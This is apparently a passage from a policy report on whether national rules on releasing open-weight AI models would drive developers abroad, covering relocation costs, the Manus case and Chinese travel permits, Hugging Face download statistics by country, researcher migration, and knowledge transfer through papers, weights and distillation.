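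If researchers react to a burdensome rule roughly as they do to a tax, a laboratory that recruits heavily from abroad is therefore much more exposed than one staffed by locals. A larger research operation at home reduces that exposure. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate when their employer did more of its research there. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, a separate study of American states, likewise found that inventors respond less to taxes where more people in their field work in the same state, according to a summary by Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues for the Cato Institute.

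The closest parallel to a release rule is the enforcement of non-compete agreements, which also restricts what people may do with their knowledge. These agreements stop employees from joining a rival, usually for a year or two after they leave. Michigan had banned their enforcement since 1905, but in 1985 the state legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting its antitrust law. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used patents to test whether inventors then left for states that still refused to enforce non-competes.

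Of the Michigan patents they studied, 0.24 percent marked an inventor's move to one of those states before the change, and 0.32 percent did afterwards. In the comparison states, which never enforced non-competes, the share fell from 0.20 to 0.13 percent. Relative to inventors there, Michigan inventors' risk of leaving roughly doubled. Among inventors with above-median citations the relative risk nearly tripled, though mostly because fewer of them left the comparison states. Marx and colleagues found no significant effect when they pretended the law had changed in Ohio instead, or when they looked at transfers within a company, which non-competes don't restrict.

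These flows are small, but the people who left Michigan were disproportionately the ones it most needed to keep. Marx and colleagues also describe an engineer at an internet search company in New York whose employer threatened to sue when he accepted a job with a competitor. The competitor moved the job to its California office, where courts don't enforce non-competes. An AI company with laboratories in several countries could do the same for a researcher who wants to work on open models, provided the researcher can get a visa.

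### Staying without publishing

A developer can comply with a rule on releasing model weights without moving, by no longer publishing them. A tax on profits applies to nearly everything a company earns in a country, so the company can avoid it only by leaving or earning less.

Suppose releasing a model's weights is worth $15 million a year to a developer, perhaps because open models attract staff and paying customers. Complying with the release rule costs $20 million a year, while leaving the cluster would cost $45 million a year, including both the lost rent and the move itself. Complying costs less than leaving, so the developer meets the condition for staying. But it would lose $5 million a year if it complied and released the weights, and $30 million a year if it moved and released them. It therefore stays and withholds the weights, which avoids both losses.

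The outcome changes if releasing is worth more or if leaving costs less, as it might for a start-up with few staff:

| Developer (millions of dollars a year) | Value of releasing | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving | Comply and release | Leave and release | Stay and withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 15 | 20 | 45 | −5 | −30 | 0 |
| Release worth more | 60 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
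| Start-up that can leave cheaply | 15 | 20 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

The second developer complies and the third leaves. A developer leaves only if leaving costs less than both complying and the value of the release. A company can often stop releasing weights and keep its main business, so a release rule should drive away fewer developers than an equally costly tax.

Whether the rule has worked depends on what the ministry wants. If it wants to keep dangerous models off the internet, a developer that withholds its model has done what the ministry hoped for without an outright ban. If it wants developers to keep publishing but with better safeguards, the rule has failed even though every company is still there, and counting departures would not reveal that failure.

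Employees may also disagree with the company's choice. Moving the whole firm would cost $45 million, but five researchers who would rather publish their work could move for far less. They might not be able to train a comparable model without their employer's chips, so the danger is greatest when a well-funded developer abroad is ready to hire them.

### Manus and the travel permits

A company that moves may not escape its old government. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus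 Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that re-incorporating there let the company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China's authorities soon opened an investigation, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed the order. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again.

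Manus got around an American rule by leaving China. It didn't move to escape a release rule or any Chinese rule on AI. Still, its move shows that a young company can give up its home cluster within months when the money is elsewhere. In terms of the condition, American capital was worth more to Manus than being near its Chinese neighbours and the cost of moving combined.

The order to Meta matters more for large developers. Beijing reversed a sale between a company based in Singapore and one based in California, which makes moving look much less attractive to the next Chinese founder. If the old government can still harm a company after it moves, the company gains less by moving, and C is smaller than it first appears. However, the order did not undo the move to Singapore. A developer that only wanted to publish weights, without selling itself to an American company, might have given Beijing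 less to block.

China has since made it harder for people to leave. Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need official permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg story, adds that since early 2026 the authorities had been restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg's sources said that the purchase of Manus had increased officials' fear of losing technology and talent, and that officials planned to extend the travel restrictions to more people.

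Such controls used to apply mainly to university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to the Korean report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). Wider rules on leaving the country took effect in September and include exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

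The travel permits don't change the agglomeration rent, but they make moving harder. An engineer who can't take her family abroad without permission will put up with a great deal before she emigrates, and a company can't relocate a team that isn't allowed to travel. If Beijing stopped its developers from publishing weights, it would have little reason to fear that the leading ones would move abroad to publish them. It's hard to imagine Washington or Brussels requiring engineers' children to get permission to travel, so they would have to rely much more on making people want to stay.

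Permits also have a drawback, because they only hold people who are already in China and important enough to be on the list. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A student who expects to need permission to leave once she is successful has a good reason to go before then, and one already abroad has a reason not to return. The policy could keep today's leading engineers in China while reducing the number who replace them.

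### Capital, chips and customers

Local knowledge may have little to do with why AI developers stay. They also need investors, customers and huge numbers of chips, and any of these could give them a stronger reason to stay than what they learn from their neighbours. The patent evidence partly supports this objection, since Arora and colleagues found that citations that could not reflect learning were just as local as the rest. The tax studies don't rule it out. Brülhart and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish firms that attract one another from firms that gather around a fixed local resource.

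Even in Baldwin and Krugman's model, the rent firms earn by gathering in the north comes from cheaper goods and from selling to a large market without paying to ship across the border, not from learning. The rent rises as trade gets easier, because one location can't serve both countries when trade is impossible. It then falls, and disappears once trade costs nothing, because location no longer matters. Sending model weights across a border costs almost nothing, so a developer's rent from this source should be close to zero.

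Governments can make it expensive again to serve a country from abroad, even if sending a file is cheap, by requiring a local licence to serve its customers or local offices to win its public contracts. Developers then stay for their home market largely because the government has made it hard to serve from outside.

The condition does not depend on the source of the rent. A developer that would lose $45 million a year by leaving can bear the same burden whether the loss is in know-how or in customers. Developers could therefore accept national rules instead of moving even if local spillovers turned out to be negligible.

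But how secure that hold is depends on why developers stay. If they stay to learn from one another, each departure makes the cluster less valuable to the rest, so a few exits could lead to many. If they stay for chips or capital, a sudden collapse is less likely, because one company's departure does the others little harm and may even leave more for them. However, a rich rival can build data centres and fund start-ups within a few years, while a large pool of experienced engineers takes much longer to assemble. A limited supply of chips can even give developers a reason to leave. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, so a Chinese developer might hope that moving abroad would improve its access to chips, as it improved Manus's access to money.

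If customers are a developer's strongest tie to a country, a ministry would do better with a rule that covers everyone who sells in its market, since developers can't escape it by moving. But a developer that publishes its weights for free from abroad and earns its money elsewhere has no sales in that market to lose.

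## Where open-weight models are made

A national rule on releasing models binds only the developers a government can reach, so a ministry first needs to know how many of the world's open models come from its own country. The best evidence is the download data from Hugging Face, a model library. Researchers have used this data to work out which countries' organisations publish the most popular models, but the results depend heavily on how they count.

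### Two counts of the same library

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per model per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which leaves 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads. Most of the analysis also excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because neglected software keeps downloading old models for years without anyone using them.

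The researchers looked up each organisation by hand and assigned its models to the country where it has its headquarters. They put organisations that exist mainly online, or have no main base in one country, in a separate international category. To protect individual users' privacy, they did not assign them to countries.

The project's best-known figures come from a public dashboard that accompanies the paper, not from the paper's own table. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, Chinese developers made the models behind 44.2 percent of downloads, and American developers 27.9 percent. These figures cover downloads in 2025 during each model's first year, and include repeat downloads. As Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) point out in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, a user may download the same model every time they need it, or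 do so deliberately to push it up the rankings.

| Who published the model | Dashboard: downloads in 2025 | Paper: models from August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 44.2% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Individual users | 13.9% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| United Kingdom | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The dashboard's shares imply about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025, nearly three times the total in the paper's five-year record. The two columns cover different periods, but repeat downloads probably explain most of the difference. A company's test software might download a small Alibaba model hundreds of times a day, while someone who runs models through LM Studio, a desktop program, needs to download each one only once. The paper's count is therefore closer to the number of people who choose a model, and the dashboard's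 is closer to the amount of traffic it gets.

China ranks ahead of the United States in both columns. But the dashboard's figures would suggest that Beijing has authority over the makers of models that account for nearly half of the world's open-weight downloads, while the paper's figures would suggest about a sixth.

### How concentrated is production?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

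H = Σ sᵢ²

With shares in percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) runs from almost zero, when there are many tiny producers, to 10,000, when one producer has everything. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues scale the index from 0 to 1 and also use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant has nearly everything. H depends mostly on the largest shares, while the Gini coefficient reflects the whole distribution, including the hundreds of thousands of models that hardly anyone downloads.

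For countries, the index calculated from the dashboard's shares is 44.2² + 27.9² + 2.7² + 2.4², or about 2,745. This leaves out the 21.1 percent of downloads not attributed to a country, as if they came from many tiny producers whose squared shares are close to zero. Treating them as one producer adds 21.1², or 445, and raises the index to about 3,190.

It is unrealistic to count each individual user as a separate country or to count them all as one country. They live in China, the United States, Germany and elsewhere, so their downloads belong in those countries' shares. If they all lived in China, the index would be over 5,000.

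| Treatment of downloads with no country | Index from the dashboard | Index from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Many tiny producers | 2,745 | 568 |
| One producer | 3,190 | 3,886 |
| All in China | 5,056 | 5,855 |
| Left out, with the other shares scaled up | 4,410 | 3,158 |

In the paper's figures, 57.6 percent of downloads are not assigned to a country, so the index could take almost any value. The last row, which covers only downloads assigned to a country, is more informative. China and the United States together account for 91 percent of those downloads on the dashboard and 78 percent in the paper.

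A regulator can't tell from these records which uploaders in the missing share fall under its country's law. It would have to identify them one at a time, and many would turn out to be abroad.

The 57.6 percent figure overstates the problem for a rule about base models, though. One online group, lmstudio-community, accounts for 16.4 percent of downloads in the paper's recent period, over two thirds of the international category. It mostly repackages other developers' models to run on home computers, which it could not do if those developers had not published their weights.

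Longpre and colleagues have a second method that deals with this. They follow each derivative back to its original and credit the download to whoever made that. Individual users still come out with a large share. Part of the reason is that a model stays credited to its uploader when nobody has recorded what it came from. Many individuals' most popular uploads are also small image tools, which are of little interest to a ministry worried about cyberattacks. (A later section covers what individuals can make.)

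### From American companies to Chinese ones

Until late 2022, three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads of open-weight models, and the United States as a whole for more than 60 percent. After Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, was released that year, volunteers made thousands of add-ons for it, many for particular artistic styles. Among the most downloaded models, companies' share fell from 69 percent in 2022 and earlier to 37 percent in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration across models, developers and countries, and found that it fell sharply in all three.

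It began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Together they had 14 percent of downloads in the paper's recent period, and China as a whole had 17.1 percent. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows the same fall and rise with a cut-off of six months instead of one year.

All these figures mix different kinds of model. Text generators made up only a fifth of the 2025 downloads in the paper's sample of popular models, and the rest included speech recognisers, image generators and programs that sort documents. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent language models from 24 organisations. Counting downloads by both people and software, the Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, the American models 723 million and the European models 163 million.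 A year earlier, the American models had been ahead, with 177 million downloads to the Chinese models' 97 million.

Lambert and Brand have no category for individuals because they chose which developers to follow. They also didn't remove repeat downloads the way Longpre and colleagues did, so their totals probably favour small models that software downloads repeatedly. Those totals give a concentration index of about 4,500 if Europe is counted as one country.

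China's lead in these figures depends on Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and without them China would have about 208 million, far behind the United States. Qwen was also the base for 69 percent of new derivatives uploaded in February 2026. If Alibaba alone stopped publishing weights, whether on Beijing's orders or for its own reasons, the national totals would soon change substantially.

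Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year. The American share was 36.5 percent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. In August, Hugging Face compared the largest open models that each country released. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of that report, the largest Chinese model released each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion.

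By the end of November, Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's, made up the majority of the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Users had made over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone.

### Made, downloaded and used

The "44 percent of downloads" figure describes who published the models. It doesn't measure how much AI people in China use, because the people downloading the models could be anywhere.

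Suppose Alibaba trains a model in Hangzhou and a volunteer in Brazil compresses it. A cloud company in Frankfurt downloads the compressed copy, and a bank in Nairobi pays the cloud company to run it. This is one download of a model with no country if we classify models by uploader, but one download of a Chinese model if we trace the copy back to the original. Neither count would include the questions the bank sends the model, which might number a million a day. China could have prevented the release, Germany can regulate the cloud company, and Kenya can regulate the bank.

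Hugging Face reports that models tend to get the most use in the regions where they were developed, partly because developers look for models that represent their own languages well. But its published country shares don't show how much of each country's use depends on foreign models, which a government would need to know before restricting them.

Some of the most downloaded models are little known. Users and software downloaded one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to Hugging Face's August report, as cited in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022, and none dated from 2026. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most liked.

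Lambert and Brand measured actual use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose and counts the tokens, or units of text, that each model processes. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8 percent to more than 70 percent in 14 months. Individual companies' shares often differed greatly from their download figures. Meta's Llama models had the second-highest total of downloads, but their recorded share on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied data only for each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model was among them. A model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2 percent of the tokens by January, without a comparable number of downloads.

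Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they thought its customers and choice of models were too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. The data also excludes everyone who runs a model on their own machines. So nobody has a good count of how much people use open models in each country. Worldwide, closed models accounted for 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue in a November 2025 study by Nagle and Yue that Longpre and colleagues cite.

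### The companies that make strong base models

A ministry concerned about dangerous capabilities can ignore most of the library. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads where the size is known, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, as 华尔街见闻 relates. Far fewer organisations can train models of that size from scratch. These are the main ones that had published the weights of strong base models by early December 2026:

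| Company | Headquarters | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Hangzhou, China | Qwen |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou, China | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Moonshot | Beijing, China | Kimi |
| Z.ai | Beijing, China | GLM |
| Xiaomi | Beijing, China | MiMo |
| MiniMax | Shanghai, China | MiniMax M series |
| Tencent | Shenzhen, China | Hunyuan |
| Nvidia | Santa Clara, California | Nemotron |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | gpt-oss |
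| Thinking Machines Lab | San Francisco, California | Inkling |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Ergo |
| Mistral | Paris, France | Mistral Large |

Amazon, the newest of these developers, released Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI. Arcee AI, a small American company, has also trained a large model from scratch, which makes thirteen developers in all. Google, Microsoft, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publish mostly smaller models.

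No government has authority over all thirteen companies, though a regulator that did could block nearly every strong open base model before its release. China can give orders to seven of them and the United States to five, while Mistral answers to France and the European Union. More countries may soon matter. In 2025 South Korea chose five companies, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive domestic models, and by February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once.

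Each country has few enough leading developers that a ministry could meet with all their heads at once. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters as of May 2026, all made by five companies: DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Across all sizes, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral accounted for about 82 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

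But a rule based on a fixed list of companies would soon miss some that mattered. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other files in 2025. Xiaomi took a quarter of OpenRouter's open-model traffic within weeks of a release. A rule covering any developer whose training run was large enough would be safer.

Upload counts give a misleading picture of a country's base-model developers. The chip designers AMD and Nvidia each published over 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation, but AMD's very large ones were conversions of other developers' models. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in that period were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips. The US government could forbid AMD to publish its version of a Chinese model, but people could still download the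 original.

### Clusters within countries

Eight of the twelve companies in the table have their headquarters in Beijing, Hangzhou or the San Francisco Bay Area. The clustering is even stronger when measured by downloads. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both in Hangzhou, account for more than half of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Adding Meta, in Menlo Park, California, brings the total to about three quarters.

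A company's headquarters is a weak guide to where its engineers work, and neighbouring companies don't necessarily learn from one another. Some of the Beijing companies do draw people from Tsinghua University. Z.ai began as a spin-off from the university, and Moonshot's founder studied there. Hangzhou is a less clear example of a cluster because one company, Alibaba, accounts for most downloads of the models made there.

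Concentration in a few companies probably matters more for a release rule than concentration in a few cities, since one national law covers every city. Download counts can't show whether the clusters make developers reluctant to leave the country.

In Longpre and colleagues' data, companies account for about two thirds of downloads of American and Chinese models but only about a third of downloads of German ones, because non-profits and other groups play a larger part in Germany. A ministry that could regulate only companies would miss much of Germany's output, though little of it is likely to be at the frontier.

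### What the download counts miss

The largest gap in the download counts above is Chinese platforms. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions that Alibaba also publishes Qwen on its own site, ModelScope, which none of the counts include. Hugging Face became inaccessible from mainland China in 2023, which gave people there a strong reason to use ModelScope or an unofficial mirror instead. The counts therefore understate downloads inside China, and probably the worldwide share of Chinese models too. However, repeat downloads inflate the dashboard's Chinese share, and nobody has worked out which error is larger.

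Download counts also miss most large-scale use. A cloud company can download a model once, store its own copy and serve it to thousands of customers, but in Lambert and Brand's data it counts for less than a student whose program downloads the model twice. They argue that the overall trends still hold because other measures of use show the same pattern. Their argument is reasonable for the shift from American to Chinese models, but less so for the ranking of individual companies, as the cases of Meta and Xiaomi show.

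Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their download records. If a government had forced a popular model off the site before then, its earlier downloads would be missing, so these records are a poor way to study the effect of past removals.

The assignment of companies to countries is sometimes arbitrary. Lambert and Brand count AI21 Labs as American, although its main base is in Tel Aviv, and Hugging Face's own models as European, although its headquarters are in New York. These developers are small and hardly affect the totals, but a similar mistake about a large one could matter a great deal, since a company may have its headquarters in one country, its researchers in a second and its chips in a third. All three governments could interfere with a release, but these statistics would credit the model only to the first country. A company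 can also move its headquarters much faster than its staff. If Manus had published open models, its move to Singapore would have changed them from Chinese to Singaporean in the statistics, even though Beijing still had enough power over the company to undo its sale.

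## How knowledge of model building crosses borders

AI developers patent little of what they know, so patent citations are a poor guide to how long their know-how stays in Beijing, Hangzhou or the Bay Area. The evidence on how it leaves is better. Engineers move abroad, teams publish papers and code, companies release weights, and rivals train their models on another model's answers.

### People who move

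An engineer who moves takes her judgment with her, including her sense of which experiments are worth a month of chip time. She leaves behind her old employer's data, code and chips, and most of the colleagues who knew the parts of the work she didn't.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked the common belief that Chinese developers learned their trade from engineers returning from American laboratories. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and pieced together each person's career from the institutions recorded there. The Hoover Institution published their update, which adds two later papers, in June 2026.

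| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of DeepSeek's researchers therefore appear to have trained and worked only in China. Of the 49 researchers in the first study with experience in the United States, 31 had spent just one year there. The US government could not have prevented most of these careers by refusing visas.

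DeepSeek's core researchers are more international than the rest. Thirty-one researchers appear on all seven papers, and only 10 of them have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 DeepSeek researchers who have worked or studied in the United States are the most cited group. American training may therefore have mattered more to DeepSeek than the share of its researchers with US experience suggests.

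These figures are rough because OpenAlex records where people published, not where they studied. Someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything there would appear to have no experience outside China. Other engineers probably appear to have American experience they lack. The first study's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for babies and toddlers, so OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek engineers with other people of the same name.

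In the update, 70.3 percent of the researchers who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. A bigger problem with the finding that most of them went home is that the sample contains only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it would miss a Chinese researcher who stayed in San Francisco to work for OpenAI. By contrast, The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed up 100 top Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in an earlier study and found that the vast majority still worked for American institutions.

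For *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Based on where they took their first degree, 57 percent came from China and 13 percent from the United States. Of the Chinese group, 69 percent now work in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

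The study found 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States for every American doing so in China, according to a New York Times story published in October and reprinted as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one. The ratio compares how many people were in each country at the time, many of whom had moved years earlier, so it does not show how many moved in 2025.

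Carnegie's percentages imply that the United States depends on migrant researchers much more than China does. Researchers who came from China and work there make up about 39 percent of the sample (57 percent × 0.69), and 41 percent of the sample works in China, so only about one in twenty researchers there came from elsewhere. In the United States, 89 percent of home-grown researchers stay. By the same calculation, they make up about 12 percent of the sample, but 34 percent of the sample works there, so roughly two thirds of America's researchers took their first degree abroad.

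Akcigit and colleagues found that foreign star inventors respond far more to a country's taxes than domestic ones do. If AI researchers react similarly to release rules, the United States risks losing many more of them than China does. Half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list cited in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

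Beijing can interrupt this channel by refusing people permission to leave, as it has begun to do. Washington can refuse them entry, but that keeps their skills in China. Ma and Yang think tighter American visa rules are one likely reason more Chinese researchers now stay at home. Many people in the sample decided where to study or work years ago, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out, so the full effect may not have appeared yet.

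If fewer people move between the United States and China, know-how should become more local in both countries. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, told the broadcaster CNA in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). More local know-how would strengthen each government's control over its own developers, but it would not stop papers and files from crossing borders.

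### Papers and code

In December 2024, researchers at MIT and Nvidia published a technique called Gated DeltaNet. It addresses a problem with the usual design of language models, in which the model compares each token with every earlier one, so that doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Gated DeltaNet instead keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes, and updates it after each token:

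S_new = α S_old (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

Here v is the new information, k is the label it is stored under, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the table unchanged. The number β sets how strongly to write, and α sets how much of the old table to keep. The update first erases some or all of what the table held under that label, then writes in the new information. Because the table doesn't grow, processing each token takes the same amount of work however long the text is.

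Moonshot, in Beijing, published a variant of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, in which different parts of the table can fade at different rates. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that uses this variant. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, traces the connection in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. The idea came from an American university and an American company, and it took about 19 months to reach one of the world's strongest models, in China. Most of that time probably went on testing the technique at larger scales, which American teams had to do too. Lambert himself used Gated DeltaNet in a model for the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

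Ideas also travel in the other direction. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published ResNet, a design in which each block of a network adds its result to its input, giving x + F(x) instead of F(x). This made much deeper networks trainable, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 counts ChatGPT and Gemini among the systems that use the idea. ResNet's lead author, Kaiming He, now works at MIT and Google DeepMind, but other developers could use the published equation without hiring him.

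Methods that a paper leaves out are harder to copy. Moonshot estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as its predecessor, K2, and credits the new architecture "together with refined training and data recipes". A rival can copy the equation in an afternoon, but it can't learn from that phrase how Moonshot chose its data. It also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the recipes without running expensive experiments of its own.

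A government could stop researchers in its own country from publishing, but it can't take back what foreign engineers learn from a paper once it is public. It would therefore have to act before anyone knew which papers mattered. In December 2024, Gated DeltaNet was one of many proposals for making models cheaper to run, and nobody had yet shown that it would work in a model the size of K3. The US government would have had to hold back many useless papers to block Gated DeltaNet.

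### What a file of weights contains

Publishing a model's weights shares much more knowledge than publishing a paper does. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that weights encode much of what a model has learned. They also reflect thousands of decisions by the people who trained it. If a team is good at judging which web pages make useful training text, its model will be better, and anyone who downloads the model benefits without having that skill. In this sense, an open release turns some of a team's tacit knowledge into codified knowledge.

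However, someone who wants to build the next model can't recover the skill from the weights file. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but the weights contain no list of the texts it used or discarded. They also contain no record of how the 30 people credited with data annotation on the V3 paper decided what a good answer looked like.

Failed experiments are missing too. In the V3 paper's abstract, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, DeepSeek reported that training was remarkably stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier version. Engineers usually learn how to get a run like that from ones that went wrong. The often-cited $6 million cost of V3 covered only the final run, while outside experts put the true cost of computing closer to half a billion dollars. The difference presumably includes chips that DeepSeek went on using, but probably also experiments that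 outsiders never saw.

People who download a model can still learn from it by taking it apart and training it further. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had trained Llama, an American model, to reason in the style of R1, and people in the United States could then download the result. Using existing models saved DeepSeek from training small ones from scratch, but its staff did not learn from this how Meta had made Llama.

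Only the developer's home government can keep weights from reaching the public, and it has to act before the release. It can't share the weights with allies and withhold them from rivals.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". In its most direct form, the student learns from the probability p(w) that the teacher gives to every possible next token w. Training adjusts the student's own probabilities, q(w), to make this quantity as small as possible:

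L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

L is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60 percent and another 30 percent, the student learns that both are plausible. A developer who has the teacher's weights can calculate all of these probabilities. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it chose, so they need more examples to teach a student the same thing.

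But even a few thousand written answers can be useful. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a version of Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They could then reuse the examples without going back to OpenAI.

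American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June.

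The US government joined in a month later. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios still called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

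On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Caixin Global reported that the agencies also accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

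A US official told Reuters that when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm promises. On 27 July the Chinese commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). China publicly objected to the three agencies' accusations the day after they appeared (Associated Press, 2026).

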